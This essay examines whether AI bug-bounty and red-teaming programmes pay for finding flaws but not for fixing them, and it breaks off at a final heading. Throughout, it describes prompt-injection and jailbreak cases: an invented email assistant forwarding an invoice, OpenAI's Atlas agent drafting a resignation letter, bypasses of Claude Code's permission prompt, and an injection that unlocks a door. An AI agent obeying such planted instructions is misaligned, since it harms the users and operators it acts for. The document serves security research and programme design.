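# Do AI red-teaming and bug-bounty programmes reward finding flaws without rewarding fixes, and how could they be redesigned?

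## How a finding becomes a fix, and where the money is paid

AI red-teaming is the practice of deliberately trying to make an AI system fail, so that the people responsible for it learn of its weaknesses before someone exploits them. Developers' own staff, contractors, public institutes and contest entrants all do this work. A bug bounty offers outsiders money for valid reports of flaws, either on a standing basis or for a limited time. Both practices come from computer security, where a good report usually leads to a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw. Critics of the AI versions complain that developers pay people to break their systems but pay no outsiders to help repair them, and that the same kinds of break keep working.

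### Who takes part

The researchers in these programmes are security professionals, academics and hobbyists from outside the developer's company. The developer builds and runs the system, and if the model stays on the developer's own servers, only the developer can change it. Often a bounty platform such as Bugcrowd or HackerOne hosts the programme, receives the reports and may do the initial sorting. A contest sponsor provides the prize money and need not be the developer of the system under attack. Public institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test models for a government. They can tell a developer what they found but cannot repair the model.

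An open bounty takes reports from the public. OpenAI (2026) launched one in March for ways of abusing its AI products that are not ordinary security flaws. An invited bounty admits only researchers whom the developer has approved. In one, OpenAI (2026) offers $50,000 for a single technique that defeats its biology safeguards, and accepted applicants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. A prize contest sets a task and a closing date and pays the winners. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) worked much like a contest, with $25,000 for the first entrant to complete the task. A contracted red team works under an agreement with the developer, and the agreement can cover defence as well as attack. OpenAI's partnership with the security firm Cathedral Systems seems to be an example. According to TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient*, researchers from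 both organisations will look for vulnerabilities and improve the existing defences.

AI bounty programmes are recent. OpenAI opened its first in April 2023, with rewards from $200 to $20,000, but excluded problems with the model's own behaviour (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program*, 2023). In August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for certain jailbreaks (Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*). By November 2026, OpenAI had raised its top security reward to $172,000 with bonuses (Help Net Security, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026).

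### What they look for

A jailbreak is user input that makes a model give output its developer meant it to refuse. Some jailbreaks are harmless, such as getting a polite chatbot to use rude language, which OpenAI says does not merit a reward. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of forbidden request. For a homework helper that refuses to swear, give away the endings of novels or write a pupil's essay, it would be a single prompt that gets past all three refusals. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for one prompt that obtained answers to all ten of its test questions, and $10,000 for doing so with several prompts.

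Prompt injection means instructions that make an AI system act against the wishes of its user, or of its operator, the business that has built a product on the model. In the direct form the attacker types the instructions. A visitor to a furniture shop's chatbot might tell it to forget about furniture and write poems about cats. In the indirect form the instructions sit in content that the system reads. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve the candidate. (He is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and signs without a surname.)

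The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in an indirect injection, which affects what developers can do about each.

### From discovery to disclosure

The full process is discovery, report, triage, payment, mitigation, retest and disclosure. In an invented example, a company sells an email assistant that can read a mailbox, summarise it, and write and send replies. A researcher sends her own test account a fake delivery notice containing an instruction for any AI assistant to forward the latest invoice to an outside address. When she asks the assistant to summarise her unread mail, it forwards the invoice.

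After discovering a flaw, a researcher writes a report describing the steps of the attack, the harm that could follow and how often the attack works. OpenAI's safety bounty requires a success rate of at least 50% for attacks that hijack agents (AI systems that take actions for a user).

The next step is triage, in which the developer or the platform checks whether the report is valid, new, in scope and serious. This takes a lot of work. Meta's bounty for Muse, an AI agent that shops and handles email for its users, drew more than 630 submissions, of which 64 were valid, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*. HackerOne now uses AI agents to close obvious spam and duplicates (Ng, *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*). In October 2026, Google stopped taking product vulnerability reports in its open-source bounty until the end of the year because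 automated submissions were rising and most were invalid (company statement in TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*).

Payment usually follows triage, and the amount depends on how severe the flaw is. Meta bases payment on the maximum security impact its own staff can establish. In a version of its Bugcrowd terms that predates the recent increases, OpenAI set payment by each vulnerability's priority and promised to fix valid ones in good time. It gave public credit only if the report led to a code or configuration change, but did not apply that condition to payment.

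Some rules encourage repair. OpenAI now multiplies the reward for high-quality reports, because a reliable demonstration of the flaw helps its engineers develop a fix. It also says of its safety bounty, "The goal of this program is to reward for bug fixes" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*). But the rule requires only that a clear set of recommended steps could address the flaw, so the researcher does not have to supply a fix. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), which surveyed 264 AI companies, found that a few vendors also ask reporters to propose a mitigation. These rules help developers start the repair, but none makes the reward depend on whether the repair works.

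After payment, the developer's engineers take over. A mitigation is any change that makes the reported flaw harder to exploit or less harmful. A retest is a new attack on the changed system to check whether the mitigation works. In the email case, the researcher would be well placed to run the retest because she knows how she built the first attack, but under a rule that pays per finding, she will earn nothing more from this finding.

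The last step is disclosure, which is usually coordinated, meaning that a flaw is reported privately first and published after a fix or an agreed deadline. Under its older terms, OpenAI aimed to give permission to publish within 90 days of receiving the report. For software flaws, OpenAI also reserves a CVE, a public identifier that lets users and tools track a vulnerability, and later links it to an advisory.

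This order is typical, but it can vary. A developer may fix a dangerous flaw the same day and pay the reward weeks later.

### Why a model seldom gets a patch

Meta fixed two of the flaws it paid for in Muse in very different ways. One researcher received $300,000 for finding an authentication check that accepted requests it should have rejected. Meta shut down the affected service and removed the mistaken assumption from the design. The other flaw, which earned $90,000, was a prompt injection in which a malicious web page got the agent to do things its safeguards should have blocked. Meta says that its classifiers, programs that sort inputs into harmful and harmless, now detect the original technique and 100 variations of it. eWEEK points out that Meta's disclosure includes no independent check of that result and no count of false alarms. Even if the result is right, attackers can still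 try other variations.

David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into an ordinary web form. Programmers solved SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command in advance and pass the visitor's text separately, as data, so the database can never execute it. A language model instead receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one run of text, and predicts what comes next. Developers can train a model to favour some parts of that text, but it may still follow instructions in the others. He therefore doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries can eliminate SQL injection.

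Jailbreaks are similarly hard to fix, because refusal is also learned behaviour, not a line of code that someone can correct. OpenAI said it excluded model safety issues from its security bounty because they are not discrete bugs that it can fix directly. OpenAI has an interest in saying this, since it would otherwise have to pay for those reports. But the British agency, which would not have to pay, takes much the same view, at least of prompt injection.

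### Three depths of mitigation

Without a patch, the company behind the email assistant still has choices, and they differ in how much of the problem they reach.

The shallowest fix is to block the reported input. The company adds the researcher's sentence to a list of forbidden phrases, the same message no longer works, and the flaw is closed on paper. David C warns against this approach because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. Our researcher translates her sentence into Portuguese, and the invoice goes out again. If triage counts the translation as a new finding, she may collect a second reward.

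A deeper mitigation blocks the whole family of attacks, either with a filter or by training the model further. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used training to protect the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI built an automated attacker, a language model that drafts an injection, tests it on the browser agent in simulation, and revises it before settling on a final attack. In one demonstration, an email planted in the user's inbox led the agent to send the user's boss a resignation letter when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks it had found and released that version to all Atlas users.

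Such training would probably protect the email assistant from the delivery notice, its Portuguese version and many similar messages, but it would not stop every attack. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks have come to resemble social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters use on people. One message that outside researchers reported in 2025 read like a routine follow-up about staff records, and it worked half the time in testing. Filters usually miss such messages because spotting them amounts to spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully solved.

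The most fundamental mitigation is to limit what the model can do when it is fooled, since it sometimes will be. David C relays a rule from a public exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. A stranger has no right to send mail from the user's account, so an assistant should not be able to do so while reading a stranger's message. OpenAI uses a milder version in ChatGPT. A safeguard called Safe Url tries to detect when information from a conversation is about to be sent to a third party, and either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

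If the email company adopts the strict rule, the delivery notice may still fool the model, but the invoice stays where it is, whatever the notice's language or wording. A hijacked assistant can still do some harm, such as writing a false summary. The rule also prevents the assistant from reading a new message from the user's accountant and sending back the invoice by itself, which may be what the customer bought it for.

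A fix at this depth also works better against injections than against jailbreaks. Removing the model's ability to send mail stops an injection from emailing out an invoice, but when the model's answer is itself dangerous, there may be no tool to remove. The developer then has to rely on filters, further training and limits on who may use the model.

Developers can also respond to a finding by warning users. In September 2026, Meta added a clearer safety warning to Muse after an outside researcher used its bug bounty to report a flaw that could expose users' emails and files, according to Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*. Meta may also have made other changes, but a warning alone does not change the model or its permissions.

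A lasting fix has to work against variants of the reported attack and attackers who adapt, and it has to survive later updates to the model. Blocking a specific phrase fails as soon as someone rewords it. Training the model against the whole family of attacks works better on variants, but a later model may not retain the effects of that training. Limiting the model's permissions is most likely to last because it doesn't depend on how the model responds to an attack, as long as nobody loosens the limits in the next release.

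### The charge, taken apart

The complaint that these programmes reward breaking and neglect repair runs together three claims:

1. Findings trigger payment, and repairs do not.
2. Researchers put their effort where the payment is.
3. Developers leave flaws unfixed, either because of the way the programmes pay or for reasons of their own.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. Meta paid for the authentication flaw as a finding and also repaired it, so rewarding findings does not by itself prevent fixes. Fixes can also happen without a bounty. OpenAI's own attacker found the Atlas weakness, and the company retrained the agent without any outsider claiming a reward. Flaws can also go unfixed when no bounty hunters are involved. Piao and colleagues recall an academic team that reported a weakness in several commercial language models, got little response, and saw most of the providers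 leave it unfixed at the time. Many people put effort into finding jailbreaks for fun and post them online, and a new payment rule might not change what they do.

The third claim's causal link, from payment rules to neglected fixes, needs the most support. The volume of reports could plausibly tie up engineers who would otherwise build mitigations, but Google's pause is evidence that triage was overloaded, not that repairs were abandoned. Developers have more obvious reasons to leave flaws unfixed. A model flaw rarely has a patch, and the mitigation most likely to last can remove something customers want. If those reasons explain most of the neglect, a bonus to researchers for successful fixes would go largely to the wrong party, because researchers cannot retrain the model or change what the assistant may do.

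## Deciding what the programme is for and which flaws it accepts

Whoever runs a programme has to decide what the findings are for before writing any rules. Most obviously, the developer can collect flaws so that its engineers can fix them. A programme can also measure how easily a system breaks, to inform the public or whoever decides whether to release it. These purposes call for different reports, and some of the arguments about scope seem to arise because the organisers never made clear which purpose their programme had.

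OpenAI's public safety bounty is meant to get flaws fixed, and its rules, as ITPro quotes them, exclude "requests for general product improvements". OpenAI's private biology bounty looks more like a test. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required entrants to find one prompt that, from a clean chat, got answers to all five set questions without triggering moderation.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs a similar test of its safeguards. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) lists four objectives: finding universal jailbreaks, continuously assessing how well the safeguards work, testing whether the company's monitoring detects attacks, and giving people one legitimate place to report jailbreaks that are already public. Fixing flaws is not among them, but the terms let Anthropic use submissions for safety research and model development, so it presumably fixes some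 of what it finds. Participants get free access to a version of the newest model with the same classifiers as the live one, which makes the results more likely to apply to the model the public uses.

### When an unfixable flaw is worth paying for

Suppose the company with the email assistant holds a trial before launch. It gives ten testers a week and a mailbox each, and seven of them get the assistant to forward an invoice to a stranger. The engineers know of no change to the model that would stop all seven attacks. The company can still launch without the sending feature, launch to a few customers who understand the risk, or wait. The prize money was well spent even though nothing was repaired, because the company learned about the flaw in time to make that choice.

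In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic offered rewards for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased safeguard system, on topics related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It expected some future models to need stronger protections under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling more dangerous models, and wanted to stress-test those protections first. A jailbreak found before release is a reason to delay or restrict the release, even if nobody knows how to fix it.

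So a programme shouldn't refuse a report just because nobody can fix the flaw. But this argument for accepting the report depends on somebody using the result. If the email company would have launched on the same day with the same features whatever the testers found, it paid for a result it had already decided to ignore. A confidential result can inform the company's decision but not the public.

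The defence also fails when a finding adds nothing to what people already know. OpenAI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both doubt that anyone will eliminate prompt injection, so another demonstration that it is possible has very little value. Findings are still useful if they show how much effort an attack takes, how often it works or whether the last version was easier to break.

Bounties are rather bad at answering those questions. A successful claim shows that someone broke the system, but not how many people tried and gave up. If nobody claims the prize, the safeguards may be strong, or the prize may have attracted little interest. A programme that pays only for success gives entrants no reason to write up their failures. An invited programme does better because the developer knows whom it admitted and, if it gives them their own version of the model, can count their attempts.

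Rules about known flaws should also depend on the programme's purpose. When Google (2023) first set criteria for reports about its AI products, it refused to pay for issues it already knew about. That makes sense if the purpose is repair, because the engineers learn nothing from a second report. But a programme meant for measurement might pay for evidence that last year's jailbreak still works.

### What 264 companies accept

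Most AI companies have not published a position on any of this. The broadest evidence comes from a survey by Piao and colleagues, who took company names from the research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories, including model providers, code assistants and data science platforms. After merging duplicates, they had 264 companies. They looked for each company's reporting rules on bounty platforms, in web searches and in security.txt files, which websites use to tell researchers where to report flaws. They found documents for 168 companies but no reporting channel, not even a contact address, for the other 96.

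The team sorted the text of each document under 15 headings, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour (a promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow the rules). Forty-eight companies mentioned AI flaws. The team divided the relevant passages into 422 units and coded each by theme. To check the coding, two researchers independently coded the same 100 units. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.816, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is high enough to trust the categories, though a single researcher coded the rest.

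The 96 companies without a reporting channel make up 36% of the sample. Another 40% pay for valid reports, 16% accept reports under published rules but don't pay, and the rest offer only a contact address. Only 18% mention AI flaws in their rules, compared with 48% of companies that provide models.

Where the rules do mention AI, they treat different flaws very differently. These are the numbers of times that policies placed some of the main types in or out of scope:

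| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false output presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

Policies accept prompt injection 71% of the time and jailbreaks 27% of the time, but these rates are uncertain because they rest on only 14 and 11 mentions. If two of the eight companies that exclude jailbreaks began accepting them, the jailbreak rate would rise to 45%. A company can also exclude jailbreaks from its public bounty and pay for them in a private one, as OpenAI and Anthropic both do now. The ordering is more believable than the exact rates. Companies are much more willing to accept a flaw described by its effect on someone's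 data or account than one described by the model's output.

Piao and colleagues group the companies into three profiles. The restrictive group has 103 companies: the 96 without a channel and seven, including Tripadvisor, that refuse AI reports. The silent group is the largest, with 115 companies whose rules never mention AI. Companies with such rules may still fix AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had no AI clause in its policy but patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through its agent.

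The remaining 46 companies are proactive, meaning they explain how to report AI flaws. Only nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, invite such reports and say how they will judge them. Twenty-nine add AI products or flaws to an existing list with little explanation. Eight, including OpenAI at the time, send AI reports to a separate channel that pays nothing. The policies date from August 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI began paying for some AI reports in March 2026.

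The survey also recorded companies' reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven described the model's behaviour as expected. Five cited reports that nobody could reproduce, and four accepted the risk as low. Only two, including OpenAI, said the flaw could not be patched.

The count appears to weaken the claim that companies refuse to pay for flaws they can't fix, but it may understate how often they refuse. Google explains in its programme for abuse reports that abuse risks are often inherent to product features. The only complete repair for such a flaw is to remove the feature, so Google's explanation is close to admitting that the flaw can't be patched.

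Many AI applications run on another provider's model, so the application company sometimes cannot make the repair itself. A researcher who breaks such an application may not know which company to tell. Piao and colleagues recommend that application companies either forward such reports or name the provider and point to its reporting rules. If the email company rents its model, it may be unable to fix the model's behaviour, but it can still change the assistant's permissions, which it set itself.

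The flaws that companies accept reports about are also a poor match for the incidents that become public. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation account for 41% of the incidents that the survey linked to these companies, but only 5% of the companies accept reports about these problems. The incident database relies heavily on news coverage, which probably inflates the share of embarrassing output and misses security flaws that were fixed quietly. Piao and colleagues point out that nobody expects a spell-checker to stop correcting the spelling in abusive messages. They conclude that companies should track these problems, but not that they should pay for reports about them.

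### Whose session, and whose harm

Google has given the fullest public explanation of why a developer might refuse jailbreaks. In Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, written in late 2024, the company gives three reasons:

1. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the user who typed it, so its impact on other users is hard to judge.
2. Google rewards the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to say when two jailbreaks are the same one.
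3. A model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, and stopping them all may be infeasible.

The first reason is the weakest, because a jailbreak can endanger people outside the session, as when someone extracts help with a weapon. It does hold for a user who tricks a chatbot into swearing. Google seems to have partly accepted this, since it conceded in the same post that jailbreaks have real negative effects. It also said it planned grants for selected researchers to study them, partly to work out how to classify their impact and recognise duplicates.

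The second reason is serious. Anthropic's May 2026 policy for its public bounty gives one reward for all vulnerabilities that share an underlying cause. That rule is sensible for ordinary software, and it would stop our researcher from collecting a second reward by translating her delivery notice into Portuguese. But it is unclear what counts as the underlying cause of a prompt injection. If it is the particular wording, every paraphrase is a new vulnerability, but if it is the model's tendency to follow instructions wherever they appear in its input, the first person to report an injection has claimed the reward for all of them.

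Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user for permission before running certain commands, and researchers keep finding ways to bypass this request. Anthropic says in its policy that it is working on a more complete fix. It still welcomes reports of these bypasses, but will probably close them as duplicates if the planned fix would cover them. A developer has good reason not to pay repeatedly for reports of a problem it is already fixing. But new bypasses would be especially useful for checking the fix, and the researchers who could supply them have been told not to expect a reward.

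*How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a dedicated Google reward programme for AI vulnerabilities in October 2025, but Google's position has changed less than this might suggest. According to SecurityWeek, the programme excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues because Google does not consider a reward programme the right format for problems with content. Google still encourages people to report them.

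The exclusion can't cover every prompt injection, because Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs* describes one that qualifies, in which an indirect injection makes Google Home unlock a door. It presumably covers injections that produce only objectionable text. Google sorts reports by outcome, and an unlocked door is a security problem however the attacker caused it.

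The public programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude jailbreaks and leave them to separate, narrower programmes. The safety bounty that OpenAI opened in March 2026 pays for attacks in which hidden text hijacks a victim's agent, and also covers other plausibly harmful actions by agents. OpenAI leaves jailbreaks to private campaigns on particular kinds of harm. These were periodic in March, but in July OpenAI made the one on biology permanent. Anthropic's public bounty covers its infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which researchers can report by email with no promise of a reward. The unpaid disclosure programme it replaced had the same exclusions, as the earlier text kept by Anthropic (2026) shows. To be paid for a jailbreak, a researcher has to apply to Anthropic's separate model safety programme, which seeks universal techniques that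 reveal detailed information about biological threats.

### How often an attack has to work

All three companies want reports that their staff can reproduce, which is harder with a language model than with ordinary software. Google found that even a well-written report with a clear screen recording was sometimes not enough to reproduce a flaw. Closely related models respond differently, later tuning can make a flaw disappear and reappear, and the same model may give different answers to the same input. When a reviewer tries an attack and it fails, she can't tell whether she made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works only once in a hundred attempts.

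A minimum success rate limits how many attempts it takes to see an attack work. If an attack works with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At OpenAI's 50% threshold for hijacked agents, five attempts give a 97% chance of seeing it. If the attack works 1% of the time, five attempts give about a 5% chance, and reaching 95% takes roughly 300 attempts.

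The threshold therefore saves a great deal of labour, but it is a poor measure of danger. If someone sends a hidden instruction to 10,000 mailboxes and it works one time in twenty, about 500 assistants will still follow it. Under a strict reading of the rule, reporting that attack earns nothing. It would be better to ask researchers how many times they tried and succeeded, and to judge the success rate together with the harm. Automated testing makes 300 attempts less of a burden than it sounds, at least when each attempt is cheap and harmless to run.

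### A flaw as a broken promise

Google also observed that a valid bug is hard to define when people control a system through ordinary language. A 2024 exercise at DEF CON, the hacker convention in Las Vegas, tried one solution. Participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. To establish a flaw, they had to show that the model behaved differently from what its documentation described, and an objectionable answer was not enough by itself.

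This definition is attractive because it always gives developers something to fix. If they can't change the model, they can correct its documentation so that people deciding whether to use it have a more accurate account of it. The same programme then covers both measurement and repair. Anthropic's public bounty now has a similar provision, under which the company may, at its discretion, give a token reward for reports that lead it to describe a security risk in its documentation.

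A developer that promises little in its documentation is unlikely to be found in breach of it, so the definition rewards vague documentation unless someone else sets a minimum for what it must cover. Correcting the documentation, like warning users, also leaves the system's behaviour unchanged.

### If only fixable flaws earn money

The most worrying argument about scope is that accepting only fixable flaws would reverse a programme's priorities. The programme would pay researchers for flaws that engineers can fix quickly, but not for the deeper ones that come from how the models work.

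OpenAI's rules come closest to setting such a condition. In the announcement of its safety bounty, the condition covers only flaws outside the listed categories, which may earn a reward if they open a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The programme's full rules seem to apply the condition to every report, but they accept mitigations, so a filter that catches most versions of an attack would probably count.

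Even so, the condition favours narrow fixes, since few remedies are as discrete as adding a phrase to a blocklist. A researcher who instead recommends limiting what the email assistant may do could be treated as requesting a general product improvement, which OpenAI cannot reward under its rules. There is no public record of OpenAI rejecting a report on this ground, but the wording allows it.

Companies do pay for some deep flaws, so the prediction that nobody will is too strong. Prompt injection is as deep a flaw as these systems have, and OpenAI and Google both pay for it when it harms somebody, as do most of the companies that mention it. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay for universal jailbreaks, another deep flaw, through their biology programmes. Whether a flaw can be fixed doesn't explain this pattern well. Companies pay when an attack reaches another person's account or data, and a few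 also pay when the possible harm is catastrophic.

That leaves a gap for flaws that involve neither hijacked agents nor biology, such as a jailbreak that reliably gets a model to write convincing fraud scripts. Anthropic would accept a report of it by email without promising any money. OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes it as a jailbreak, and Google's reward programme also excludes it. The person who finds it can report it as a favour, post it online for the credit, or keep it to themselves. This is a failure of scope, though a smaller one than you would expect from the argument.

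Developers reply that if they paid for flaws they couldn't fix, reports would swamp triage. Reviewers are certainly under strain. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says that there are 15 times as many duplicates as in 2023 and that reports are three times as long on average, as researchers use AI agents both to find flaws and to write them up. Google warned in March 2026 of a surge that included hallucinated bugs, then paused part of its open-source bounty in October, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*. The open-source project curl ended its bounty altogether in January after a rise in unreliable reports, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*.

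But these floods struck programmes for ordinary software, where valid flaws can usually be patched, and most of the submissions behind Google's pause were invalid. Requiring flaws to be fixable doesn't help with invalid reports, because a reviewer has to establish that a flaw exists before asking whether anyone could repair it. Google's early reports about AI also led to repairs about as often as reports across its whole reward programme, although Google had excluded jailbreaks from the start. It received more than 140 AI reports in the first year, and about one in six led a product team to make a mitigation.

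The reply is stronger for jailbreaks, because the flood of reports could be valid. Anyone with an automated attacker could submit thousands of different working prompts, and Google's problem of telling one jailbreak from another would then take a great deal of work to solve. A standing offer open to every kind of jailbreak would probably collapse within weeks.

The biology programmes avoid this problem without asking whether the flaw is fixable. They limit who may enter, set the questions in advance, and require a technique that works on all of them, so a reviewer can mark a submission against a known standard. A developer could do the same for fraud or hijacked agents, with a new set of questions and a fixed budget. This approach sacrifices breadth, because success or failure on five biology questions is a very poor guide to how readily the same model will help a fraudster.

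## Setting the payment, and how researchers respond

After deciding which flaws count, an organiser has to specify exactly what triggers a payment. People who look for flaws for a living read the terms closely, so a small change in wording can change what they work on.

### What each rule pays for

An ordinary bug bounty pays only for the first valid report of a flaw. A researcher who spends another week finding out why her attack works may lose the whole reward to someone who submits a rougher report sooner, and she has good reason not to discuss a promising lead with anyone. The odds also get worse as more people join. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites evidence that when more researchers joined a bounty platform during the COVID-19 pandemic, duplicate reports rose disproportionately, which lowered the expected earnings from valid work.

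Many programmes also scale the reward to the severity of the flaw. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the reward table that Google adopted in July 2024. Someone who can run their own code on one of Google's most sensitive services earns up to $101,010, and someone who finds a minor flaw in a low-priority acquisition earns $200. This encourages researchers to look where an attack would do the most damage, but it also gives them a reason to exaggerate how severe a flaw is.

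Developers also set the relative price of different kinds of flaw, perhaps without meaning to. Tom Quinn reported that OpenAI's safety bounty opened with a maximum of $7,500 when its security bounty paid up to $100,000. A researcher who could do both would probably choose security, where a flaw is also more likely to have a patch.

OpenAI's biology bounty pays its full prize for a complete result. That prize was $25,000 for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. In July, OpenAI raised it to $50,000 and extended it to the next model, GPT-5.6. An entrant who gets four of the five answers may receive a smaller award, at OpenAI's discretion. The 2025 contest had a fixed second prize for entrants who needed several prompts, but the April 2026 terms did not.

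This all-or-nothing target is easy to judge, but it encourages entrants to refine one prompt until it works on every question, though the engineers might learn more from an account of which questions were easiest and why. NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push* reports that the smaller awards can go to findings that offer useful insights into improving the model's safety, so OpenAI could use them to pay for such accounts. But researchers will find it hard to plan two weeks of work around an award if they aren't told the amount in advance.

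Contests can divide a prize pool by leaderboard rank, which suits organisers who want many attacks in a short time. The scoring determines what sort of attacks they get. If every successful break earns a point, an entrant with one good trick will reword it many times and aim it at the weakest model. If only the top ten places earn money, people who fall behind early may give up, and the leaders will keep their methods secret until the contest closes.

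Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests models for the large AI developers, opened its biggest contest so far in October 2026. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for indirect prompt injections. Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios every week until 2 November. Participants attack the models in simulated environments, with the models' safeguards in place. (The company also runs private contests, sometimes on models without safeguards, for vetted people who sign non-disclosure agreements.) A human participant has to direct each AI agent under test, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent. Participants win money for tricking the models, and any fixing is left to others. The weekly releases probably also encourage participants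 to move on to the next scenario instead of working out why the last attack succeeded.

### How OpenAI's top reward adds up

OpenAI's November 2026 terms for security flaws combine several of these rules. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT earns a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* reports that OpenAI raised its maximum from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025 and invited grant proposals on software patching in the same announcement. The November terms kept that maximum but changed the level of ordinary rewards and the bonuses added to them.

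Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives the calculation behind the headline figure. OpenAI multiplies the base by 1.30 if the feature is recent, by 1.15 if the report is of high quality, and by a further factor if the researcher has reached the highest of five loyalty tiers. The total of $171,925 implies that the loyalty factor is also 1.15:

$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

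Few people will ever receive that sum. A more realistic guide is OpenAI's example of a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. Clubic reports that the reward for it would rise from $6,500 to $51,577, which is a $30,000 base with the same three bonuses applied.

Only the quality bonus has much to do with repair. It is worth $4,500 on a $30,000 flaw, enough to pay for several days of careful work, but only $150 on a $1,000 flaw. So the bonus should improve reports on flaws that already pay well and do little for reports on low-paying flaws.

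The bonus for recent features is twice as large, and it may work against lasting fixes. New features need attention because few outsiders have tested them, but a researcher who retests an old feature to see whether last year's mitigation still holds would presumably not qualify.

Loyalty tiers are harder to judge. They give experienced researchers a reason to stay with one company's products instead of moving to whichever programme pays best that month. Someone who has attacked ChatGPT for two years should know where the earlier weaknesses were, and could check the repairs well if the programme paid her to.

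### Ten hours of search or ten hours of repair

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the general problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). An employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. If the employer pays more for the measurable tasks, the worker does more of those and less of the rest, because time and energy are limited. A familiar example is a teacher who is paid according to test scores and drills pupils for the test at the expense of everything else they might learn.

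The model also has an implication for how large the reward should be. Leave aside the worker's dislike of risk, and suppose that an hour of search is worth *S* to the developer, an hour of work on mitigations is worth *M*, and each extra hour of search displaces *d* hours of work on mitigations. The best rate of pay for an hour of search is then

*S* − *d* × *M*

If the researcher would never have worked on mitigations, *d* is zero and the developer should pay the full value of the search. If each hour of search replaces an hour of mitigation work, and the two are about equally valuable, the developer should pay almost nothing for search alone. The right payment therefore depends heavily on whether bounty researchers would otherwise do useful work on mitigations.

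Suppose a researcher has ten free hours and is already competing for a $25,000 biology prize. She thinks that spending them on more searching would raise her chance of winning by 5 percentage points, which is worth 0.05 × $25,000 = $1,250 on average. She could instead design a mitigation, which the developer would have a 20% chance of adopting. Without a bonus for adopted mitigations, she would keep searching. With a bonus of *B*, designing the mitigation would be worth 0.20 × *B* on average, so *B* would have to be $6,250 to match the value of searching.

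When a developer doubles the prize to $50,000, as OpenAI did, the fix bonus needed to compete with it also doubles, to $12,500. The developer could lower that bonus by telling the researcher more about its safeguards, so that her fix is more likely to be adopted. If the chance of adoption rose to 50%, a bonus of $2,500 would match the original prize. These sums assume that she is indifferent to risk and cares only about money. A cautious researcher might accept a smaller fix bonus, since a 20% chance of being paid is less risky than a 5% chance.

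The same paper contains a good reply to all this. When one task is easy to measure and another is hard, the employer can give them to different people and pay each in a way that suits the task. Developers already pay outsiders prizes for finding flaws and engineers salaries for building the mitigations. Outsiders can then ignore repair without much harm, provided the engineers have time to do it.

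The multitask model explains quite well why bounty researchers seldom offer fixes, but it explains much less well why a developer would leave a known flaw unfixed. Under the current rules, programmes do lose work that the finder could do more easily than anyone else, such as explaining the cause of the flaw or attacking the proposed fix.

### What happened when Google raised its rewards

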